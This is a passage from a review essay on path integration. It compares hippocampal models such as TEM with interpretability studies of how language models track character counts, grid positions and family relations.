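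When rodents received a reward on every fourth lap of a track, some of their hippocampal cells fired mainly on one particular lap, and both models reproduce this finding. TEM developed such cells because its position code came to represent all four laps, while the clone model assigned a different clone to each lap. A resemblance to hippocampal cells therefore can't show whether a network has a separate movement code. Recordings from the entorhinal cortex might be more informative, since TEM predicts lap-coding cells there. Nobody had looked for them in this task when Whittington and colleagues published the model.

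Rambaud and colleagues left TEM and the clone model out of their comparisons because neither can process a sequence in parallel, so it is unclear how the clone model would have done on their longer walks.

### How much did the designers build in?

An architecture with one channel for position and another for content can show that the separation is useful, but not that a network without those channels would develop it. Two other recent models have this limitation because their designers supplied almost all of the position code.

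He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, gave a network a set of repeating cycles modelled on grid modules and a memory it could search by the state of those cycles. The only part that learned was a controller, which decided when to move the cycles but never received their states. It could find out only what had happened the last time the cycles were in a given state. He and Wu argue that the model generalises because the controller relies on the relation "same state as before", which doesn't take new values as the input grows, as position would. After training on strings of at most five symbols, the model was given larger cycles and reversed a string of a million symbols without error.

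Peng, Dong and Wu (2025), in *Vector Quantization in the Brain*, used fixed bumps of activity from continuous attractor networks as the position code and set by hand how each action moves them. The model learned only to translate images into bumps and back. It predicted images further ahead, including on street scenes, than models that first learn to compress images and then learn to predict changes. So a ready-made movement code can help with realistic images as well as random symbols.

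The models differ in what their designers left to training:

| Model | Supplied by the designers | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| TEM and its transformer version | Separate position and content codes, labelled actions, one matrix per action | What each matrix does |
| MapFormers | One channel that adds up rotations and another for content | Which tokens are moves, and how each one changes the position |
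| Clone-structured graphs | Labelled actions and a set of clones for each observation | How actions lead from clone to clone |
| He and Wu | The cycles and the memory search | When to move the cycles |
| Peng and colleagues | The position code and the effect of each action | How images correspond to positions |

MapFormers go furthest towards answering the objection, because they learned which tokens belonged in which channel. But one channel could only rotate, and Rambaud and colleagues chose its initial rotation speeds to suit the size of the grid. They report that this choice has a major effect on how the network represents position.

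The task also favoured separate codes. Because objects were placed at random, a network could predict them perfectly only by remembering what was where and tracking the moves. Whittington and colleagues had used random observations for TEM to be sure that its codes came from the structure of the graph. In the real world, though, neighbouring places tend to look alike, so a network can often predict what comes next without a separate movement code.

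The standard transformers in Rambaud and colleagues' experiment had no dedicated channel. The four-layer version scored 0.82 under training conditions, so it had learned something useful, but its fall to 0.68 on the harder test suggests it had not found a general rule for updating position. These networks were small, with at most two attention heads per layer, so their failure is only weak evidence about large models.

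The objection matters less if TEM is a theory of the brain. Evolution could have built the separation into the brain's anatomy, and the division between the medial and lateral entorhinal cortex suggests it did. Evidence that learning alone can produce the separation has to come from networks without a dedicated channel for movement, such as ordinary language models.

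## How does a language model keep count of its position in a line of text?

Emails, source code and scanned court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line will end, a language model needs a count of the characters already in it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, solves this problem. The model gets no separate input for its position in the line, so it must have learned how to represent it.

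The model receives text as a list of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. It also has to infer the width of the page from earlier lines. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters and leaves room for eight more. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its preceding space and the full stop, so the model should predict a newline, the character that ends a line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

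Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it to widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku was predicting the newlines with high probability by the third line.

### From token lengths to a character count

The model's initial vector for each token contains information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count of the characters since the last newline. Gurnee and colleagues found that these heads affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs, the layers' other main components, which process each token separately.

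They explain the principle with an imaginary single head that gives each token since the last newline a small, fixed share of its attention and leaves the rest on the newline. Each token contributes a vector in the same direction, with a length proportional to its number of characters, while the newline contributes nothing. If the share is 5%, then after "element with atomic number", whose four tokens have 7, 5, 7 and 7 characters including spaces, the newline still has 80% of the attention and the head's output has a length of 0.05 × 26 = 1.3. This length grows in proportion to the number of characters, but the attention runs out after 20 tokens.

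Each of Haiku's real heads attends only to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads switch at different distances from the newline, so they cover different parts of the line. One head switches after about four tokens. Before that, it pushes the estimated character count towards 5 to 20, since so few tokens cannot contain many more characters. Once it no longer attends to the newline at all, about eight tokens must have passed, so it pushes the estimate towards 40 characters, adjusting down if the tokens it attends to are short and up if they are long.

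Each head's estimate is therefore rough, but their combined estimate is fairly accurate. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the count (R² = 0.93), and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

### Ten features along a curve

Gurnee and colleagues used dictionary learning and found ten sparse features that are each active over one range of character counts. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Because the ranges overlap, two features are active for most counts. Together, the ten cover lines of up to 150 characters. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the place cells of an animal on a straight track.

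The ranges widen as the count increases, which Gurnee and colleagues call dilation. The model's code is therefore more precise near the start of a line than near the end of a long one. Humans and animals also perceive small numbers more precisely than large ones, so they can tell 5 from 8 more easily than 105 from 108.

Gurnee and colleagues also described the code as a curve. They averaged the activity in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 average vectors lie along a twisting curve, called a feature manifold, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance. The ten features correspond to directions spaced along this curve. The researchers could reconstruct the average vector for any count quite closely by blending the two or three nearest features.

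The curve makes the resemblance to place cells less striking. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes how each sparse feature captures only part of a curved manifold. Dictionary learning describes activity with straight directions, so it needs several of them to follow a curve, and each will be active along one stretch. The place-like ranges may therefore be partly a product of the method. They are not arbitrary, since dictionaries of different sizes produced very similar ranges. But such features show only that the model has a smooth code for the count, which is among the weaker kinds of evidence for path integration because smooth curves can also come from the statistics of the training data.

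On a curve through several dimensions, the vectors for different counts can all have similar lengths and still be well separated. A simpler code would store the count as a distance along one straight direction, and a linear probe can read the count from the activity after the second layer with an R² of 0.985. But neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to survive noise, so in that code the vector for 150 characters would have to be far longer than the vector for one. Transformers also rescale their vectors between layers, which removes most of the information in a vector's length.

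### Why the code ripples

With 150 dimensions, the model could make each count's vector similar to those of the counts immediately next to it and unrelated to all the others. Fitting the vectors into six dimensions has a side effect called ringing, in which the similarity between two vectors falls below zero, rises above it again and keeps oscillating as their counts move further apart. The probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to recognise individual counts show the same pattern, with a strong response at the correct count and faint secondary peaks on either side.

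The waves behind path-integrating codes help to explain this. Suppose that a code places counts around a circle and has five dimensions of equal strength: a constant, a pair of units that makes one turn around the circle, and a pair that makes two turns. The similarity of two counts separated by an angle θ is then

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 for identical counts, 0.65 at 36 degrees, 0 at 72 degrees, −0.25 at 108 degrees, 0 at 144 degrees and 0.2 at 180 degrees. A few slow waves cannot produce a narrow peak without ripples elsewhere.

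The echoes in Haiku's code are weak, and later steps have to work despite this interference. The echoes could be mistaken for the repeated firing fields of a grid cell, but a grid cell fires at full strength in every field.

### Sensing the end of the line

The model stores its estimate of the line width at the newline tokens, in a code much like the one it uses for the character count. To detect whether the end of the line is near, it has to compare the width stored at an earlier newline with the character count at the current token. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that make this comparison and called them boundary heads.

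A boundary head compares a query made from the count with a key made from the width. Before this step, the directions for count and width match best when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25 (1 would mean they pointed the same way). In the head's query and key vectors, the best match is almost 1 and occurs when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when only a few characters remain. A randomly chosen head from the same layer produced almost no pattern.

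One fixed linear map effectively shifts the count curve forward so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The map has the form of a movement operator because it has to shift the code by roughly the same amount from any starting count.

For example, a pair of units could represent position as an angle that turns two degrees per character. A count of 42 would be at 84 degrees and a line width of 50 at 100 degrees, so the two would match if the head turned the count by 16 degrees. The same rotation would match any count with a width eight characters larger, such as 92 with 100 or 132 with 140. One pair would give only a blurred signal, because the match would be 0.91 with 20 characters remaining, compared with 1 with eight remaining. In a second pair that turned ten degrees per character, the match would fall to −0.5 with 20 remaining, so combining the two pairs would give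 a sharper signal.

Most curves have no linear map that slides every point along by the same amount. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its neighbours along the curve and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve that resembled Haiku's, but curves formed this way do not generally have such a map. Curves built from sine and cosine waves do, because a shift rotates each sine and cosine pair by its own angle. Haiku's count curve is close to this kind. Waves capture at most 10% less of its variance than the best possible set of the same number of dimensions.

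Dilation probably accounts for some of the gap, and it should make the shift inexact. When the code is stretched at the start of the line and compressed towards the end, the same rotation moves a high count by more characters than a low one. But the map cannot be a lookup table, because a matrix acting on six dimensions has only 36 entries, and specifying where each of 150 counts should go would take 900 numbers. The matrix is also part of the model's weights, so the researchers did not create it by fitting to the data.

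An attention head could not make this comparison if the count and the width were each encoded as a single number on a straight line. It could only multiply the two numbers, perhaps after rescaling them or adding a constant, and the product would keep rising or falling as the line of text grew longer, without peaking near the boundary.

The model uses several boundary heads with different offsets. One of them gives similar outputs with 5 characters left in the line as with 17, so it could not measure the distance alone. The other heads' outputs vary most at other distances, and adding all the heads' outputs gives a two-dimensional curve along which the model can distinguish every number of remaining characters in the relevant range. Gurnee and colleagues liken the resulting features to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall.

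### Whether the next word fits

Near the end of the network, the model combines the number of remaining characters with the length of the word it expects next. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph, so a straight line can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

Gurnee and colleagues drew this boundary using average activity, then tested it on real text. Given a random place where a line should break and a random place where it should not, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors arose because the model had mispredicted the next word. Other features become active only when the expected word is too long to fit, and they raise the probability of a newline.

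The explanation is least complete for this final step. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the model handles words made of several tokens, or several plausible next words of different lengths. They also did not determine how it combines earlier lines into one estimate of the line width.

### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues removed this code to test whether the model relies on it. In one early layer, they set the activity to zero along the main directions in which it varies with the count. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. Removing the same number of random directions did not have this effect. General disruption would probably have harmed other predictions too, so this is good evidence that the model uses the code mainly to place line breaks.

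They then replaced the count with a different one, using the line about aluminum. If a is the model's activity at 42 characters and μ(c) is the average activity at count c, the altered activity is

a − μ(42) + μ(c)

The word and full stop need ten characters and the limit is 50, so a model that relies on the count should keep them on the same line when the substituted count is 40 or lower. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activity changed where the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also changed its prediction by substituting a different number of remaining characters in the two-dimensional code that the boundary heads produce.

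These substitutions are stronger evidence than the ablation because they test which count the activity represents. The demonstration used a single sentence, but the ablation covered many texts and supports the same conclusion.

In listings of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place from which it can make sense to restart a count. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that in such listings, some of the counting heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one would attend to "@@". They then inserted "@@" into the text about aluminum without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and this disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

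Most other insertions had a much smaller effect. Before any insertion, the model gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings lowered this somewhat but left the newline as the most likely prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, mostly pairs common in code, such as ">>" and "}}". The more the counting heads attended to a string, the more it tended to affect the prediction.

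"@@" also misled the model when Gurnee and colleagues asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. The error went away when the text after the "@@" was longer than the alternative. This would happen if the model measured the text from the "@@" instead of from the start, so the result supports the proposed mechanism more specifically than a drop in accuracy would.

### How far the comparison with path integration goes

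Tokens correspond to steps, and their lengths to the distances travelled. The model can't determine its position in the line from any single token, so it has to add up the lengths, or at least estimate their sum. The substitutions showed that it also uses the result. In these respects, the count resembles a position estimate obtained by path integration.

Haiku updates its count differently from a path integrator, which computes its new position from its old position and the latest movement. Heads in Haiku's first layer compute the count at "called" afresh by attending back over the line to the last newline, rather than by adding seven characters to the count at "also". Heads in the second layer also use the first layer's rough counts, so some of the estimate may pass from one token to the next, but only as a refinement.

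A model can path integrate even if it calculates every position at once. The MapFormers of Rambaud and colleagues also do this, but they add up the movements exactly, which gives the same result as applying one rotation after another. Haiku's heads instead specialise in different distances from the newline and start from a typical token length, so the same token may contribute differently at different places in the line. Haiku also has a map that shifts the count by a fixed amount, but it uses this to compare the count with the line width, not to update the count.

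Older language models worked more like path integrators. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict text one character at a time, using *War and Peace* and Linux source code. One unit's stored value started high at the beginning of each line and fell slightly with every character until the next newline. An LSTM keeps part of each stored value and adds to it at every step, so this unit carried its count forward.

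However, Karpathy and colleagues identified the unit from its activity alone and did not test whether the network used it. Every step was also one character long, so the unit could track position by changing slightly at each step, without measuring the step's length. There is thus much better evidence that Haiku uses its count than that the LSTM does, but much better evidence that the LSTM carries its count forward.

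An experiment could distinguish the two methods more directly by changing the count at one token and reading it several tokens later. The later counts should be wrong by the same amount in a network that carries its position forward, but should hardly change in Haiku, because the heads would measure the distance from the newline again. Gurnee and colleagues substituted the count at the last two tokens, because the model's prediction drew on the positions of both.

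Other counting tasks may work differently. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports that when models count repeated items, individual tokens hold a count that researchers can extract and transfer to a different context. The model could compute each new count from the previous one, but the transfer alone does not show that it does.

Gurnee and colleagues write that their biological "analogies are not perfect", but they expect the comparison to be useful to both fields. They say they do not equate the effect of "@@" with human visual illusions. Their explanation of how Haiku breaks lines does not depend on the analogy, since the evidence for it comes from the attention patterns, the shifted curve and the substitution experiments.

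### The same code in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for a similar code in open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents to a width of 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted a newline in the right place, and trained linear probes to read the character count from each layer.

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
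|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (range for Gemma-3 models) | 0.49 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for GPT-2 models) | 0.36 | 6 |

A model's family mattered more than its size. The largest GPT-2 model got 19.7% of the newlines right, while the much smaller Pythia-410m got 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suggest the difference comes from how much formatted text each family was trained on.

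The table also shows that a probe can reveal little about what a model does. The probe worked slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, although the larger model predicted far more of the newlines. It worked poorly on Gemma-3-4B, which belongs to a family that predicted most of them. A linear probe fits a straight direction, so it may do badly on a curved code that the model can use well.

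In every model except GPT-2, the average vectors for the counts formed smooth curves, and three dimensions accounted for at least 94% of the variance. Many sparse features were each active around one range of counts, such as one in Llama-3.1-8B that peaked near 62 characters. The 20 features that varied most with position had peaks across almost the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often did not mention position.

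In the web version published by T-Tech, the researchers also measured how the curve turns in its two main dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it almost always turned in the same direction, and a straight line fitted to its angle gave one full turn about every 155 characters. The curves in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B had nearly the same period, although Gemma's turned the other way and less steadily.

A rotation-based code would produce a steady turn, but the period is close to the width of the lines in the experiment. Sinii and Balagansky used only one width, so the single turn might reflect the range of counts they averaged over. Testing the same models on lines of 80 characters would help settle this. If a full turn still took about 155 characters, the period would be a property of the models.

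Using one line width also makes it hard to tell which quantity the probes decode. When every line is about 150 characters long, a token at position 100 always has about 50 characters left, so a probe that decodes the remaining space would appear to decode the count. That could be one reason the best layers came later than in Haiku, where the count emerges in the first two layers and the model calculates the remaining space afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by varying the line width.

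The study confirms that place-like features and smooth curves are common in language models that can break lines. It included no interventions, so it does not show that these models use the curves or have boundary heads.

### Brackets, tables and indentation

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, asked whether models encode other ordered quantities in the same way. In two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, they studied bracket nesting depth, Python indentation depth, table rows and columns, and the order of magnitude of numbers. The table gives the range of results across the three models.

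| Quantity | Best probe score on new tokens | Dimensions needed for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.53–0.57 | 1 |
| Table column | 0.98–1.00 | 1 |
| Indentation | 0.94–0.95 | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0.75–0.82 | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude | 0.54–0.69 (R²) | 4–5 |

They conclude that when a model can compute a quantity from the token itself, as they believe it can for bracket depth and table columns, it has a one-dimensional code tiled by place-like features. When it has to integrate information across positions, as for indentation and table rows, the code has more dimensions and the features are less selective. They found no orderly code for the magnitude of numbers.

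This rule is not general, so place-like features don't show that a model had no need to integrate anything. Haiku has ten features that tile its character count, even though the count depends on all the tokens since the last newline.

The bracket result is also doubtful. A closing bracket looks the same at every depth, so the model has to track how many brackets are still open. Bassi and Tomar found that depth in their data was strongly correlated with which bracket token appeared. Their probe was right at least 99% of the time on the tokens it was trained on but only 53% to 57% of the time on new ones (chance would be about 9%), which suggests that it had learned this correlation.

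In the smaller Gemma model, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 were also nearly identical, and only depth 0 was clearly different. A single dimension will contain most of the variance when there is one outlier and a tight cluster, whether or not the cluster has any order. Such a code is quite different from Haiku's, which needs six dimensions to distinguish 150 counts. So the codes for indentation and table rows are not less like Haiku's because they take up more dimensions.

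Bassi and Tomar also looked for heads that transform these codes as Haiku's boundary heads do. For each head, they computed the distances among the average vectors, both before and after the head turned them into queries. Their "twist score" is one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and 0.21 to 0.33 in the Gemma models. The Qwen score is about 2.4 to 3.8 times the Gemma scores, although the paper's abstract gives 4 to 10 times. The Qwen heads with the highest twist scores for indentation kept the levels roughly in order, but the heads that twisted magnitudes did not preserve order.

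But this score can miss the operation that Gurnee and colleagues found. A pure rotation slides a circular code along itself without changing the distances between its points, so a head that did this perfectly would have a twist score of zero. The low scores in the Gemma models are therefore little evidence that these models lack such heads.

Finally, Bassi and Tomar replaced the three main dimensions of each code with those from a token that had a different value. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the probe's accuracy on indentation from 0.95 to 0.28, while changing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They had chosen the main dimensions because the values differed along them, so a large drop was likely whether or not the model used the code. They acknowledge that they tested only the probe, not the text the model goes on to produce. To find out whether these models use their codes for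 depth or indentation, a researcher could substitute a different depth and check whether the model closes the corresponding number of brackets.

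## Do language models form maps of the relations they read about?

A model that reads "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol" could work out in two ways that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. It could give each person a place in the family tree as it reads, with Beth one generation below Alice and Carol two. The relation between Alice and Carol would then be available before anyone asked about it, just as a running total of steps gives the way back to the starting point. Or it could store the two sentences as separate links and combine them only when a question requires it.

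A language model could represent the relations it reads about with coordinates or with links between items. Either would be a cognitive map, since both support inferences about relations the text never states, but only using coordinates resembles path integration. Large pretrained models seem to rely mostly on links for relations they have just read. Small transformers trained only on walks through a space have formed something closer to a map with coordinates.

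### Where places are

The early evidence concerned places that models had learned about in training. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of places around the world and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' activity. The probes did well, with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) re-examined this well-known result.

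Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static word embeddings. These give each word one fixed vector that summarises which other words it tends to appear with, so no network processes the name. They still reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, presumably because texts about neighbouring places share vocabulary. Llama-2 did better mostly at assigning places to the right country. All the representations ordered places poorly within countries, although a map should provide this finer ordering.

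A map can also be distorted even when R² is high. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports an R² of about 0.86 for both coordinates in a transformer that models orbits, but a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) leaves open what role its decoded star positions play, since the models have much more accurate information about the true positions.

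### Testing a map by its consistency

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used models' behaviour to test their maps. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each sequence gave the origin, the destination and the turns, and the model had to predict the next turn. Nearly all the turns it predicted were legal.

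However, making legal moves is weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore proposed two stricter tests. The first, called sequence compression, is that the model should accept the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same intersection. This extends the requirement that a path integrator should return to its starting state after a closed loop. The second is that if two routes end at different intersections, the model should accept some continuations after only one of them.

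Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the models' outputs and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The models also failed to navigate when the researchers forced detours. The researchers concluded that the models were far from having recovered the true map.

### Reopening the Manhattan model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the most accurate of these models, one trained on random walks. They found a much better map than its behaviour had suggested, and could decode 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

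They also tested whether the model used this code. When the taxi was one move from its goal, they subtracted the vector for its current intersection and added the vector for another intersection, also one move from the goal but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would have been right from the new intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when they used random intersections.

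The model also used its earlier positions to work out its current one. Erasing its record of earlier positions made the current intersection harder to decode, but erasing the earlier moves did not. This is a clearer case of path integration than Haiku's character count, which attention heads compute from scratch at each token.

It is less clear whether the model has a movement operator or has memorised where each street leads. Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe for each type of move to predict the next intersection from the model's activity. At intersections left out of training, the probes were right for 89% of legal moves, which a lookup table could not achieve. But the activity at an intersection might already contain information about its neighbours, and a probe could read this out without applying a movement operator.

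Beckmann and colleagues trace the model's failures to interference rather than to a poor map. Thousands of intersection vectors share a small part of the model's activity, so they overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the vector for a wrong intersection can become the most active and promote an illegal move. This happened mainly late in rides that were still far from their goal, a situation that hardly ever occurred in training.

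The same problem affected the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection. The model's activity indicated the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the goal further away, with the routes unchanged, lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17. A model that fails a consistency test therefore cannot navigate reliably, but its map may still be coherent.

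Strengthening the correct position signal raised the model's compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, and its success rate with detours only from 63% to 72%. Interference at the edited layer may therefore not be the whole explanation.

The original conclusion still seems right for models trained on shortest paths. In a network of the same size trained on slightly varied shortest paths, only 17% of intersections could be decoded with at least 90% accuracy, and the network completed 0.2% of the detour tests.

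### Grids with new names

The Manhattan model was trained on a single city. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) instead gave the squares of a four-by-four grid new two-letter names in every sequence, so a network could learn the layout in training but not which name belonged to which square. They trained small GPT-2 models in two ways. The "foraging" model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. The shortest-path model was given a walk that visited every square once, then had to find the shortest path between two squares.

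One test for the foraging model was to complete a loop. After "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", for example, the next name should be "aa". The model could complete loops of up to 12 steps.

Baumgartner and colleagues then set the activity at all the earlier direction words to zero, starting at different layers. For loops of four or more steps, accuracy was near zero when the zeroing started in the early layers, but 100% when it started at layer 8 of 12 or later. By layer 8, the model had evidently moved the necessary information from the direction words to other tokens. A linear probe for the coordinates also reached its best R², 0.93, at layer 8, and the two coordinate axes were almost perpendicular. The agreement between the two results is better evidence of a useful position code than the probe alone.

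The model also represented directions separately from places. When Baumgartner and colleagues took a direction's first-layer vector from one walk and inserted it into another, the model predicted the neighbour in the inserted direction 97.4% of the time. The evidence does not include an edit to the coordinates themselves, like the one Beckmann and colleagues made in the Manhattan model.

The shortest-path model performed its learned task perfectly but completed only 3.6% of straight paths across a five-by-five grid. Its codes for squares on opposite sides of the grid's central horizontal line were nearly identical. When the researchers removed the directions at successively later layers, the model's accuracy recovered only gradually, so it kept relying on them throughout. Further training on random walks improved its performance on new grids but did not change this reliance.

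Baumgartner and colleagues describe the shortest-path models as performing ongoing path integration. These models need the directions at every layer, but that does not show that they add the directions up. The term suits the foraging model better, because that model turned its moves into a position that no longer depended on them.

The two kinds of model also differed in their task, so this experiment alone cannot show that random walks caused the difference in results. The comparison by Beckmann and colleagues is cleaner because their networks all predicted the next turn, and it also suggests that random walks matter. A model trained on random walks must be able to continue from any location, whereas shortest paths cover far fewer of the possible routes.

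### Two families spliced together

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 open-weight models trained on ordinary text. The models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The 14 test settings included family trees, height comparisons, places east or west of each other, and genes that activate or repress other genes. Each prompt stated two relations among three people or things and asked about a relation that followed from them. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when the names were random three-letter strings.

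To find out how the models stored the relations, Qin and colleagues used "mosaic" experiments, which splice together internal activity from different prompts. They recorded a model's activity at every layer as it read "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." and again as it read "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." In the first recording, they replaced the activity at the first "Beth" with the activity at "Eve", then had the model answer questions using the altered recording.

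If the model stores a relation as a label attached to a person, Eve's activity would carry the label "has mother Daisy", and the model should output Daisy as Eve's mother. If it instead stores the family's structure separately and attaches names to roles, the splice would give Beth's role the name Eve, and the model should output Alice as Eve's mother.

The models answered "Alice". They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, although the second sentence still named Beth as Carol's mother. The models must therefore have represented the daughter in the first sentence and the mother in the second as the same person, regardless of her name. When asked who Alice's daughter was, Gemma-3-27B divided its probability between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names were attached to one role.

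Two further experiments ruled out the possibility that the models simply remembered word order. Qin and colleagues swapped the position signals of the first two names, and the answers hardly changed.

### Names and roles add up

The simplest way to attach a name to a role would be to add two vectors:

activity(name, role) ≈ v(name) + r(role)

If this is right, subtracting the activity for Daisy in the first role from the activity for Daisy in the last role cancels her name and leaves r(last) − r(first). Adding this difference to Alice's activity and subtracting it from Carol's should make them swap roles, even though the difference came from a prompt about other people. In most settings, the models answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped roles. The exceptions were all in ordering tasks, where Qin and colleagues suspect that later tokens held conflicting copies of the original information.

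The interventions changed the answers in a specific, predicted way, which is strong evidence of a factored code. The language models must also have learned this separation from text, whereas it is built into the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine and MapFormers.

Qin and colleagues also located some of the stored associations. About 1% of the attention heads' keys and values were enough for Gemma-3-27B to connect names with roles in the family-tree task. Some of these led from a name to a role, and others from a role to a name. When the researchers edited only the role-to-name ones, the model gave two answers that can't both be true of a single family tree. It said that Beth's mother was Daisy but still said that Alice's daughter was Beth.

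### Links or coordinates

A factored code could still hold either coordinates or links. To distinguish them, Qin and colleagues used two prompts that differed only in the first relation. Beth is Alice's daughter in the control prompt and Alice's mother in the donor prompt. Carol is Beth's daughter in both, so she is Alice's granddaughter in the control prompt but her sister in the donor prompt.

They took the activity from the donor text for everything after the second "Beth", including Carol's name, and inserted it into the control recording. If the model updated a position as it read, it would have placed Carol by going up one generation and down one. The inserted activity would carry that result, so the model should answer that Carol is Alice's sister. If the model stored links instead, the inserted activity would contain only "Beth has daughter Carol". The model should combine this with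 "Alice has daughter Beth" from the control text and answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter.

The answers generally matched the granddaughter prediction, and the same pattern held across models and tasks. This counts against the idea that the models integrate the path before a question is asked. Their representation of Carol seems to reflect mainly the last step, so they have to go back to the first relation when asked. A path integrator would not need to, because its representation of Carol would depend on the whole route from Alice.

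There were exceptions, mostly in family trees. When Qin and colleagues exchanged the control and donor texts, Gemma-3-27B's answers to some questions about Alice and Carol followed the donor text, but its answer to another still followed the control text. Its answer to a question about Beth and Carol also got worse, although their relation was the same in both texts. The worse answer would be explained if the model represented each person's place in the family tree by coordinates. Beth would be one generation above Alice, as in the control text, and Carol two below Alice, as in the donor text, so Beth and Carol would no longer be mother and daughter.

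Qin and colleagues conclude that both kinds of information may be present but do not know why a model uses one or the other. Their prompts had only two relations, so tracking a running position would have saved the models little work. The result might not extend to a long list of directions.

### Familiar orders and new ones

Longer chains of relations allow a test from behaviour alone. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, asked language models to compare two items in an ordered series. Accuracy should rise with the distance between the items if the model represents them as noisy positions along a line, because distant positions are easier to distinguish. It should fall with distance if the model has to follow links from one item to the other, because each extra link is another chance to make a mistake.

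The models did better on pairs that were far apart in the order when they compared things they knew from training, such as countries by population, but worse when they compared the heights of people they had just read about. Fifteen of 18 models showed both effects, and people showed the same contrast in a similar experiment.

Interventions on Qwen3-32B support this explanation. Erasing the direction in its activity that encoded rank made the model worse at comparing familiar items, but not at answering after step-by-step reasoning. Removing 32 attention heads that read the stated relations had the opposite effect.

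So the positions decoded from models' knowledge of the world are compatible with the links that Qin and colleagues found. A model can have an ordered code for items that appeared many times in training and still use links for relations it has just read. The ordered code need not involve path integration, because repeated training can put the items in order without the model adding up steps as it reads.

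The foraging model shows that a transformer can also build coordinates while it reads. But it was trained only on walks through grids with the same layout, and only the names were new. Training on general text puts much less pressure on a model to specialise in one kind of space.

### One rule change for every word

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, studied a simpler structure with only two states. Each of four nonsense words required the answer "left" or "right", and all the correct answers reversed at unannounced moments. The models received the history of earlier trials as text. A model that infers the reversal from one mistake should immediately change its answers for the other three words, whereas one that learns each word separately should first get them wrong.

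Zeng and Wang compared sessions in which open-weight models made this inference with sessions in which they did not. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two rules using the models' activity for two of the words, then tested it on the other two. It was right 85% of the time in the sessions with inference and 75% in the others. The change in activity from one rule to the other was also more similar across words in the sessions with inference, with an average cosine similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.41 in the others. The identity of the word could be decoded almost perfectly in both kinds of session.

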